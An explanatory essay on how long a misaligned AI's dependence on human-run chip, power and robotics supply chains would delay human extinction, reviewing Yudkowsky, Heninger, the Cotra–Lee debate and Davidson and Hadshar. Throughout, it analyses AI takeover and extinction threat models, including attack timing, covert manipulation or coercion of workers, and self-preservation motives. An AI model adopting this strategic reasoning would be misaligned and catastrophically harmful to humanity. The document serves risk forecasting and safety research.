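# How fast a misaligned AI could cause human extinction, given the time it takes to build and replace hardware and infrastructure

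## Why an AI's dependence on people bears on how fast extinction could come

Some AI researchers think a very capable AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. AI systems run on chips in data centers, and people make the chips, generate the electricity and repair what breaks. An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on that work would eventually lose its hardware. Researchers disagree about how long this dependence would delay extinction. Some think decades, some think years, and some think a capable enough AI would find a way to avoid depending on people.

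The dispute started with a scenario in *AGI Ruin*, a list of arguments that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". In his scenario, the AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then finds someone who has no idea an AI is involved, and bribes or persuades them to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread on the jet stream, enter people's bloodstreams and attack at a set time. Yudkowsky offers this as the least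 he thinks such an AI could do.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes recalls scenarios that were common a decade or two ago, in which a small team typically builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within a very short time. Yudkowsky was their best-known advocate.

The objection to a fast extinction is that if everyone died, the machines would stop too. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, says that killing all humans is suicide for an AI that starts from something like present-day society.

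Yudkowsky partly anticipates this in his passage. Before the sentence about everybody falling over dead, he describes the AI acquiring powerful capabilities "independent of human infrastructure", with the self-copying machines as his example. The single second therefore covers only the killing, and he gives no figure there for the preparation. Both sides accept that an AI that intends to survive needs a substitute for human industry. They disagree about how long it would take to get one and whether it has to resemble existing industry.

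### Misalignment, takeover and extinction

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In a takeover, AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot take it back. Extinction means the death of every human being. An AI can be misaligned without taking over, and a takeover can happen without causing extinction.

Misalignment does not necessarily lead to takeover. For example, a customer-service program is misaligned if it has learned to flatter customers for high ratings when its developers wanted it to solve the customers' problems, but it does not threaten human control.

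An AI takeover need not kill anyone. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, defines defeat by AI as a state in which people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and people stay alive in two of those three outcomes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, writes in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AI systems could plausibly hold robust control of the world while people still did key physical work for them. An AI that commanded the armies and communications networks, and ordered technicians to keep the power stations running, would have taken over even if it had no robots.

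An AI could also cause human extinction without taking over the world. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* notes that an AI with no robots could kill everybody and itself, for instance by releasing a set of engineered viruses and then shutting down when the power failed. According to the essay, an AI needs robots, or something that does their work, only if it wants to kill all humans and rule afterwards.

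Extinction is also a much stricter condition than the collapse of civilisation. An attack that killed 99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would kill large fractions of humanity but that literal extinction seems unlikely. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

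An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them less than it may seem to. It gives the AI a reason to keep them alive and working, but the AI could already be ruling them.

### The AI production stack

The AI production stack is everything needed to keep AI running and to make more of it. Cotra outlines the stack from the quartz mine to the power supply. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes some of the work people do in it. Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and has reported on robots and self-driving cars.

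The stack begins with mining quartz, the source of silicon, and the ores of copper and many other metals that later steps need. Miners drill, blast and haul the rock, and mechanics maintain the diggers and trucks. Refineries turn the quartz into very pure silicon. Wafer makers melt the silicon, draw it into a single large crystal and saw the crystal into thin discs called wafers, while technicians tend the furnaces and check for flaws.

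The wafers go to a chip factory, or fab, where lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on each wafer and other machines etch and coat it, layer by layer. Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine work in fabs, though he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Fabs still need people because machines break, and because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which machine settings prevent which faults. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that experienced workers have it but it isn't written down.

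Other plants cut the wafers into chips, test them and mount them on circuit boards. Assembly workers put the boards into servers. Construction crews pour the concrete for a data centre, and electricians and pipefitters install its power and cooling before anyone can switch a server on. The data centre then needs uninterrupted electricity, which requires operators at the power plants, crews on the lines and, for many plants, steady fuel deliveries. Technicians replace whatever fails inside the data centre, and making the spare parts requires the same mines and factories at the start of the chain. Drivers and ships' crews carry goods between these steps. AI Impacts stresses that the steps take place in different parts of the world and that each often depends on a handful of firms.

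Some of the work an AI would need people for is easy to overlook. Lee mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it. If a material comes from one mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the work its machines cannot do.

It is unclear where the stack ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A mining truck, for example, needs tyres, the tyre factory needs rubber and machine tools, and the toolmaker needs steel. Cotra would like someone to map the stack in detail, including how many people, machines and power plants a given population of AI systems needs. Without such a map, any estimate of how much human labour the stack needs is largely a guess.

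### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a term for AIs that no longer depend on people. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure" such that, if all humans suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots able to build and maintain that industry.

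"Indefinitely" sets a high standard, because it means until the AI systems reach hard physical limits. To avoid powering down, they would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything they run on. To keep multiplying, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which they would need more mines, chip factories and power plants. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials as old sources failed, cope with the heat and pollution of their own industry, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

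Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system might be able to run every step of the stack while people still built and maintained the power plants out of habit or caution. If everyone then died, the AI might struggle to build robots for the power grid quickly enough, although Cotra allows that it could find some creative solution. She considers it a merit that the definition includes deployment, because she expects companies to hand over the work as soon as machines can do it and thinks anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important. She also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient yet, when robots do most of the work and a few people still do odd tasks of uncertain importance.

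### Three durations and the condition that links them

How soon extinction could come depends on three lengths of time. Run-down time is how long the existing chips and power supply would keep enough AI running with nobody maintaining them. Rebuild time is how long AI systems would need to produce their own replacement chips, power and robots, starting with the machines they already had. Killing time is the time from the start of an attack, or of a lethal side effect, to the death of the last human.

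Suppose that an AI attacks while people still run the stack. Maintenance stops when the workers fall ill, flee or die, which may be well before the last human is dead. From then on the stock of working hardware shrinks, and the AI has to build replacements with whatever robots and factories it controls. If the replacements start working before the old hardware falls below what the AI needs, it survives. If they come too late, the project stops half-finished with nobody left to resume it. An AI that kills first and wants to survive therefore needs

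*rebuild time < run-down time.*

To survive without people, an AI would have to be able to replace or repair every part of the infrastructure it needs before that part fails. Chips that would last ten years are of little use if the electricity fails after two months and the AI cannot restore it. The AI would also have to estimate how long rebuilding takes before it has ever rebuilt anything. AI Impacts argues that an AI that had not tested its skills across the whole supply chain would be risking its future on them.

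The alternative is to wait until machines already do all the necessary work. An attack that starts only then gives

*date of extinction ≥ date of self-sufficiency + killing time.*

Cotra points out that while they wait, AI systems could work to become self-sufficient, partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret, as the misaligned AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*. Takeover could then come years before extinction. Waiting is also risky for the AI, since people might discover its aims and shut it down, or build a rival.

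The numbers in this example are invented to show how the durations interact. In year 0, the existing hardware would run for three years unattended, and AI systems would need eight years to rebuild with the robots they have. An AI that attacks then runs out of working hardware five years before it finishes rebuilding. Each year of ordinary commercial automation shortens the rebuild time by one year. Just after year 5, the rebuild time drops below three years, and an AI that attacks then can survive. If killing everyone takes one year, the last human dies around year 6. An AI that waits for full self-sufficiency attacks in year 8, when the rebuild time reaches zero, and extinction comes in year 9 at the earliest.

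In this example, an early attack brings extinction forward by exactly the run-down time. If the run-down time were ten years, an attack in year 0 would already work. If it were two months, the AI would gain almost nothing by attacking early. The killing time matters less here because it moves both extinction dates by the same amount.

All of this assumes that the AI cares whether it survives. AI Impacts defends this assumption by arguing that an AI with long-term goals has to stay in existence to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to gather resources and control, and so less reason to kill everyone. These reasons make a suicidal attack less likely but don't rule it out, and AI Impacts notes that some humans commit murder-suicide. If an AI were indifferent to its own survival, neither condition would limit how soon extinction could come. It could take only as long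 as the AI needed to acquire the means and kill everyone.

An AI that wants to survive would have to delay extinction until it could do without people, and there are three main views of how long that would take. Lee thinks it would take decades, because cheap, durable robots that match human hands are a long way off, and building enough of them would take another decade or two. Cotra thinks it would take years, with self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten, because she expects companies to automate the physical production that AI depends on while AI itself keeps improving. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI could bypass today's industry by designing self-copying machines that need no mines, chip factories or power grid.

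## The view that dependence on human labour delays extinction by decades

AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals could not safely kill everyone until it could support itself, and Lee argues that machines will take several decades to become self-sufficient. The estimate of decades comes from Lee, because the AI Impacts argument contains no dates.

### The argument that killing everyone would doom the AI

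Jeffrey Heninger made the argument for AI Impacts in spring 2023, in a post called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI stands for transformative artificial intelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to pursue them.
2. To survive, it needs electricity and a supply of new chips, because the chips that run AI last about five to seven years.
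3. People run the power grid and make the chips. Much of what they know is local, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience.
4. An AI cannot rely on skills it has never tested.
5. An AI with long-term goals would therefore be gambling with those goals if it killed everyone before it had tested itself on all this work.

AI Impacts (2023) cautiously summarised the claim in a newsletter, writing that AI systems currently rely too much on human-supported infrastructure to easily cause extinction without putting themselves at risk. This summary leaves open how long that dependence will last.

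Heninger answers several objections. He accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to run the supply chain by itself, but says it could not be confident without testing. Robots with hands as good as human hands would not be enough either, because most people have hands that could do almost any manual job and still find particular skills hard to learn. The AI could practise first, or it could persuade or enslave skilled workers while it learned from them. Heninger's replies to these two possibilities depend on how people would behave. He says that people would probably notice an AI practising chip manufacturing, and that it would need the cooperation of workers all over the world.

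The argument does not rule out murder-suicide by an AI without long-term goals, and Heninger is not sure that a transformative AI would have them.

One commenter objected that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks partial solutions that an AI trying to solve it would notice. For example, the AI could stockpile chips or encourage companies to record what their engineers know. The commenter agrees that an AI would need people for some time and thinks the interesting question is how long. This is a fair criticism of using the post to estimate the length of the delay, but it doesn't show that an AI would not need a substitute for human industry.

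*The AI apocalypse myth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a cruder version of the argument. It says that AIs and humans live in symbiosis, so only a suicidal AI would kill humans. A commenter replied that Uber needed human drivers and still tried to develop driverless cars, and asked what would happen after the supply chain was automated, even if that took 30 years. The author agreed that AIs would eventually stop needing people, but expected robotics to take much longer than software.

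### Lee's forecast

In Cotra and Lee's 2026 debate, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20 per cent. He finds it hard to give numbers, and says his forecast comes from a strong intuition he formed while reporting on robots. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

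Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robot bodies. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts there would be enough suitable robots for it to control. Cotra leans towards thinking that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because of their software, not their bodies. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful, whereas on Lee's view even a brilliant AI would have to wait for better machines.

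### Hands and touch

Lee says that dancing, which is hard for people, is fairly easy for robots because it is just physics. Picking something up without crushing it is much harder, because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. Some of his thinking probably comes from *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose group at MIT started building humanoid robots in 1992.

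Brooks argues that companies are training humanoid robots on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla film people doing manual tasks and train robots to copy the motions. The video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object has begun to slip. People feel both through about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of each hand, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and through sensors in the muscles and tendons that measure force.

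He illustrates this with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles while turning it the right way round, and takes four times as long to light it.

Other developers have a person steer the robot remotely while a computer records the movements. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson points out that the operator feels almost nothing the robot touches and can do little more than open and close its fingers. He guesses from videos that these robots are accurate to one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

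Supporters of this training point out that machine learning has already mastered speech, images and language from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers had first worked out how to turn each of these into useful data. Telephone engineers, for example, had learned which parts of a sound signal a listener needs in order to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

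Some of Brooks's readers disagreed about how much touch matters. One, who researches robot manipulation, was impressed that the woman needed only about 20 seconds to find a new method after a lifetime of relying on touch. He said his own laboratory's robot hand, made of flexible material, handles objects reliably without any sensors. Others suggested different sensors, much as self-driving cars add lasers and radar to their cameras. Brooks replied that he did not object to those approaches and was claiming only that video from ordinary cameras would not be enough. His essay is therefore a strong objection to training robots only on ordinary video, but a weaker one to robot dexterity in general. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has already tried another method, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand, moves the robot's fingers and feels the forces on its joints.

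Brooks also sets a higher standard than an AI would need. He judges humanoid robots by their makers' promise that they will take over existing manual jobs without any changes to the workplace, but an AI could change the workplace. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines, for example by giving them bigger knobs. Brooks's other main objection is that full-size walking robots can injure people when they fall, and he advises staying three metres away from them. That danger makes the robots harder to sell now, but it would not matter to an AI after humans were extinct.

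Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". By mid-2026, he had seen no robot that could reliably help an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet, and no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he keeps to his forecast that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040.

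This is one sceptic's assessment, based on whether demonstrations convince him. Brooks's mid-2026 review gives no failure rates or repair intervals for humanoid robots. He also has a commercial interest, because he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors who expect humanoids to take over soon have asked him why he bothers. People who expect faster progress have commercial interests too. Scientific American contrasts his estimate with that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved. Cotra mentions 2025 videos from Google DeepMind in which robots coped with slight changes in their surroundings. She would like to see a graph of how robot hands are improving, and that would be better evidence than any of these opinions.

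### Repair and the last 1 per cent

A robot also has to keep working. Lee describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years. Nobody will make money from a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

Without people, robots would have to repair each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot breaks down after every five days of work and another robot needs two days to fix it. Repairs would then take up 40 per cent of all robot work, not counting the work of making spare parts. If each repair took five days, the robots could do nothing but repairs. Reliability could therefore matter to an AI as much as the number of robots.

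Lee thinks a machine that matches the human body may require a different kind of technology. A cut finger heals, and he doesn't think anyone knows how to manufacture something that heals itself. He compares this with flight, where aeroplanes beat birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks enough smart AI would probably solve the problem, though it might take decades.

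Companies may also have little reason to automate jobs completely. A simple robot bolted to the floor is often cheaper and more durable than a humanoid and can do 90 per cent of a task, as long as a person brings it the parts. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay someone to do the rest. A company saves little by removing that last worker, but an AI that intends to outlive people needs machines to do that worker's job too.

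It is also hard to predict when AI will be able to handle the last few cases. Lee recalls that ten years ago, software from the self-driving taxi company Waymo handled 99 per cent of situations correctly. It was very difficult to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent, which required a hundredfold cut in errors.

Waymo's cars still rely on people for some tasks. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Brooks, the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they asked a human to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service in the area. The cars needed very little human help, but they could not run properly when it came too slowly. Waymo then began updating the software so that cars could handle power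 cuts more decisively. Gaps like this can be fixed once someone finds them, but an AI would have to find the important ones before it was alone on Earth.

### From a working prototype to mass use

Once someone has built a robot with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired copies. He bases this on how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a combination of reliability, maintenance work and low profit margins. Brooks notes that food delivery robots still involve at least three people per delivery,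 including a remote operator who can take over if something goes wrong.

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), describes a similar delay with self-driving cars. In 1987 he attended a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. Almost four decades later, Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. He says the technologies that reshaped the world economy took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always mistakenly think this time is different. But his examples include sailing ships, electrification and container shipping, none of which could help design its own successor, as an advanced AI might.

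Lee's 10 to 20 years is plausible if production grows quickly. Cotra gives the example of factory output that starts at 1,000 robots a year and doubles annually, so that total production passes 100 million in the 17th year. Complex machines usually spread more slowly. Brooks reports that the total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or 38 per cent a year, and calls this a very high sustained rate for a complex technology. At that rate, the number of robots would take about 36 years to grow from 1,000 to 100 million.

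Slow growth in the past may also reflect weak demand. Starship had to make a profit on each delivery, whereas an AI that already controlled the economy could order robots even if they lost money. Before it had that control, it would mostly have to wait for companies to build what they found worthwhile.

Poor robot hands and slow production explain only part of the delay in Lee's median. Brooks expects robot hands to remain bad beyond 2036 and hopes for good ones by 2040. If the rest of the robot were ready by then, another 10 to 20 years of production would supply the necessary robots between about 2046 and 2060. Lee's median is at least 16 years later. The rest of the delay must come from problems such as repair, the last few tasks and missing know-how, but Lee doesn't say how much time each would add.

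### Tacit knowledge

Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories. Billions of people with good manual dexterity would still be available, so the delay would come entirely from lost knowledge. If he is right, an AI with perfect robots could face the same delay.

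Nobody has tried this, but some indirect evidence supports him. AI Impacts says that other organisations have found chipmakers' local expertise difficult to copy. Collier, the debate's moderator, says that the shortage of people with the right training always comes up in discussions about moving chip production to the United States.

Cotra first replies that AI systems would learn this knowledge while the workers were still there. Automating the workers' tasks would be profitable, so companies would train AI systems on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Lee questions how profitable this would be, because a chip factory without staff would save thousands of salaries but might not produce chips much faster. Cotra and Collier answer that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer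 TSMC can easily supply, and skilled workers are scarce. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the hard part is passing on expertise that people struggle to write down.

Collier also argues that companies may never train AI on the particular tasks of the mines and small suppliers at the start of the supply chain, where there is less profit to be made. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these tasks, just as one language model learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

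Her second reply is that AI may become so good at learning that it no longer needs the workers' tacit knowledge. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This would help an AI that waits more than one that attacks early. An AI that waited could ruin some wafers while it learned, because people would still be running the power stations. Once everyone was dead, each failed attempt would use up part of the run-down time and might break a machine the AI could not replace. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason for an AI not to attack early, but a weaker reason to expect a delay of decades, because companies could teach AI what their workers know in the years before an attack.

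## The view that machines could replace human labour within years

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She illustrates this by imagining a plague that kills every human in early 2036. On her forecast, the AI systems left behind could probably keep running and multiplying for centuries.

### Why Cotra expects physical work to follow quickly

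Cotra doubts that regulation, cultural resistance or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once machines had the necessary abilities. She argues that the industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business and that its culture favours new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she guesses that chip designers do the same. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could try to take over that part of the work. If the abilities take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will already be doing much of the work, so companies could quickly replace them with the new ones.

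This is a good argument about AI research and chip design, where the work happens on computers. It is weaker for the rest of the supply chain, because mines, power plants and grid connections usually need permits, and no AI company could easily take over thousands of suppliers. Cotra calls the question an open research problem, and her estimate of a couple of years is a judgement rather than a calculation.

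Her other main reason is that she thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do, as she believes was the case with self-driving cars. If so, the number of robots that factories are making matters a lot. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, factories made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Even if output doubled only once a year after that, factories would have made about 33 million humanoids by the end of 2035. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so this output would be compatible with her forecast if the robots are good enough and don't wear out.

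Production of humanoid robots may not keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Output of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, doubles only every eight years.

Cotra thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI might not need many robots. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 2.5 per cent chance that self-sufficient AI would exist by the end of 2026. It would most likely come about through AI that beats the world's best experts in every field, which she gave a 5 per cent chance of existing by then. This AI would quickly find better ways to organise industrial production and run everything it needed with the 10,000 or so humanoids then in production, or with other machines it could repurpose. Judging by these two estimates, such an AI would have roughly an even chance of becoming self-sufficient within months.

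### Milestones beyond self-sufficiency

Later in 2026, Cotra set out three milestones in Planned Obsolescence that describe what would happen to an industry if all its human workers stopped:

- At *adequacy*, the machines could still produce something without people, though far less than before. No major industry had ever reached this point, she wrote. If farm workers stopped today, the tractors would sit still.
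- At *parity*, losing the machines' labour would slow the industry more than losing the people's labour. People would still be better at many important tasks.
- At *supremacy*, output would rise if people left. Chess is already like this, because a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

She applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole production stack. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year, around 2031. She thinks AI could by then learn new skills, including how to control robots and make chips, from far less data than it needs now. Reaching the same milestones in AI production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

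Adequacy in AI production is close to bare self-sufficiency. An AI that killed everyone at that point might survive but would lose most of its output, whereas one that waited for supremacy would lose none. An AI that did not fear discovery or being overtaken by a rival would therefore have a reason to leave people alive for some time after it could survive without them. Cotra adds that at supremacy, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world.

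Cotra's checkable forecasts are mostly about software. In January, she guessed that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. About a month later, METR estimated this figure at roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. This makes fast progress in AI itself more plausible, but it is only weak evidence of how soon robots could run a mine. Cotra has no similar record of forecasts to support her view that this would follow quickly.

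### Why physical industry would speed up later than AI

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast robots could multiply after AI had automated mental work. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Few other people have studied the question. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses why the industrial explosion gets about 1 per cent as much attention as the intelligence explosion.

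An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in AI progress that begins when AI does AI research. An industrial explosion is similar, except that robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later because physical work is harder to automate. Physical work covers a wider range of tasks than AI research, and data about it is expensive to collect, while mental work already produces documents and screen recordings that developers can use for training.

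Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in robots to be slower at first than growth in AI. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. Robots also take longer to copy. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system almost as soon as it has trained it, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

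### People working under AI direction

Before robots can do everything, AI could make human workers more productive. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch what they did and give them advice as they worked. It could also redesign whole production lines and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold, by multiplying three factors:

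| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | Office workers move to manual jobs after AI takes over their work |

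The product is 12, rounded to about 10. The LessWrong version, *The industrial explosion*, says this could happen within a few years.

The last factor has the least support. One reader of *The industrial explosion* doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because many office workers would rather live on benefits than take manual jobs. The other two factors may overlap, since top firms may do well partly because they hire better workers. Another critic, David Manheim, thought the estimate for workers might be too low. Davidson and Hadshar assume that productivity follows a bell curve, but he argued that a few workers may be many times better than average.

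Even if the average is right, it may not apply to the industries an AI depends on most. Better advice for technicians won't make a lithography machine that already runs day and night print ten times as many wafers. Tenfold output would also require far more ore, steel and electricity.

At this stage an AI would still need people, and it might need more of them than before. But if the extra output went into building robots, the AI would stop needing people sooner.

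### Two estimates of how fast robots could double

In the next stage, machines do all the physical work as well. A network of factories directed by AI would make the parts for new robots, the machines that make those parts and eventually more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots and other machines could at first double about once a year, whereas the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

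Both of their estimates assume that AI can already do all the mental work and robots all the physical work. The doubling only starts once such robots exist, so a fast doubling time does not answer Lee's argument.

Their first estimate asks how long factories take to produce as much equipment as they contain:

*doubling time = value of factories and machines ÷ value they add each year*

The value a factory adds is what it sells minus what it buys from other firms. Davidson and Hadshar use data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which show that US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. Dividing the capital by the value added gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar print this fraction upside down in a summary table, but use it correctly in their examples. They also print both amounts in billions, but these should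 be trillions, because the US economy produced about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing was about a tenth of it.

They say the real doubling time could be longer than this figure, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of making equipment. But factories without people could run all night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. After adjusting for these factors, they conclude that the doubling time would be roughly a year or less.

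The result depends heavily on these adjustments. If half the value added still had to pay for labour or its robot equivalent, the starting figure would be about four years, and only the largest management gain would bring it down to one year. Some of the value added must also go towards replacing equipment that wears out. The calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers rely on. Damon Binder, who helped suggest this method, includes them in his own model of how industries supply each other.

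Their second estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for another one:

*doubling time = cost of making a robot ÷ value of its work each year*

A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and the source assumes it would do twice as much in each hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for a copy in five months ($100,000/$240,000 of a year). The source prints this fraction upside down too.

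That is too fast, because the $100,000 covers only a small part of the factory's cost, which a manufacturer today might spread over ten years of production. To double the number of robots in one year, the manufacturer would also have to double the number of factories and recover the whole cost of the new ones in that year. The factory cost per robot would then be ten times higher, or five times higher if doubling took two years.

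In the worst case, the whole $100,000 would be factory cost. Doubling the number of robots in one year would then cost $1 million per new robot, while each existing robot would earn only $240,000 in that time. Doubling in two years would cost $500,000 per new robot, and each existing robot would earn $480,000, so the robots would almost break even. If factories accounted for only half the original cost, the robots would break even with a doubling time of about a year and a half.

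Building factories quickly is also expensive. A new factory now takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require robots to build one in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI might remove the cost of human mental work, which they suppose is half the cost of making a robot. They trust this method less than the first.

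The calculation also assumes that robots are durable. In the simple version, a robot that wore out after five months would earn just enough to replace itself, so the number of robots would never grow. Lee's worry about repair could therefore matter even after robots had good hands.

Davidson and Hadshar are not entirely consistent about how long the first doublings might take. They say about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix, where they point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, which is ten years if each doubling takes one year and 30 years if each takes three.

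### Materials and energy

Both estimates are in dollars at today's prices, but building robots takes energy and raw materials. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that the prices of both would shoot up as soon as robot factories needed large amounts of them. Davidson and Hadshar think resources probably won't limit growth, because in the past people have found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and improved mining. But past economic growth was usually a few per cent a year, which gave mining companies decades to open new mines. If the number of robots doubled every year, new supplies would be needed much sooner.

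Another reader objected that a solar panel has to run for some time before it has produced as much energy as it took to make. If that takes a year and the number of panels doubles every year, most of their energy must go into making more panels, which leaves little for the factories and robots. Someone replied that this is a limit of present technology, not of physics. That is a fair reply about the distant future, but Davidson and Hadshar's one-year estimate is meant to hold for current physical technology.

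### Why growth could speed up

The doubling time might shorten as more robots are built. In many industries, unit costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. If the cost of making a robot halved, the same factories and workers could make twice as many, and the number of robots would grow twice as fast.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they looked at other industries:

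| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

They treat computer chips as an exception and conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

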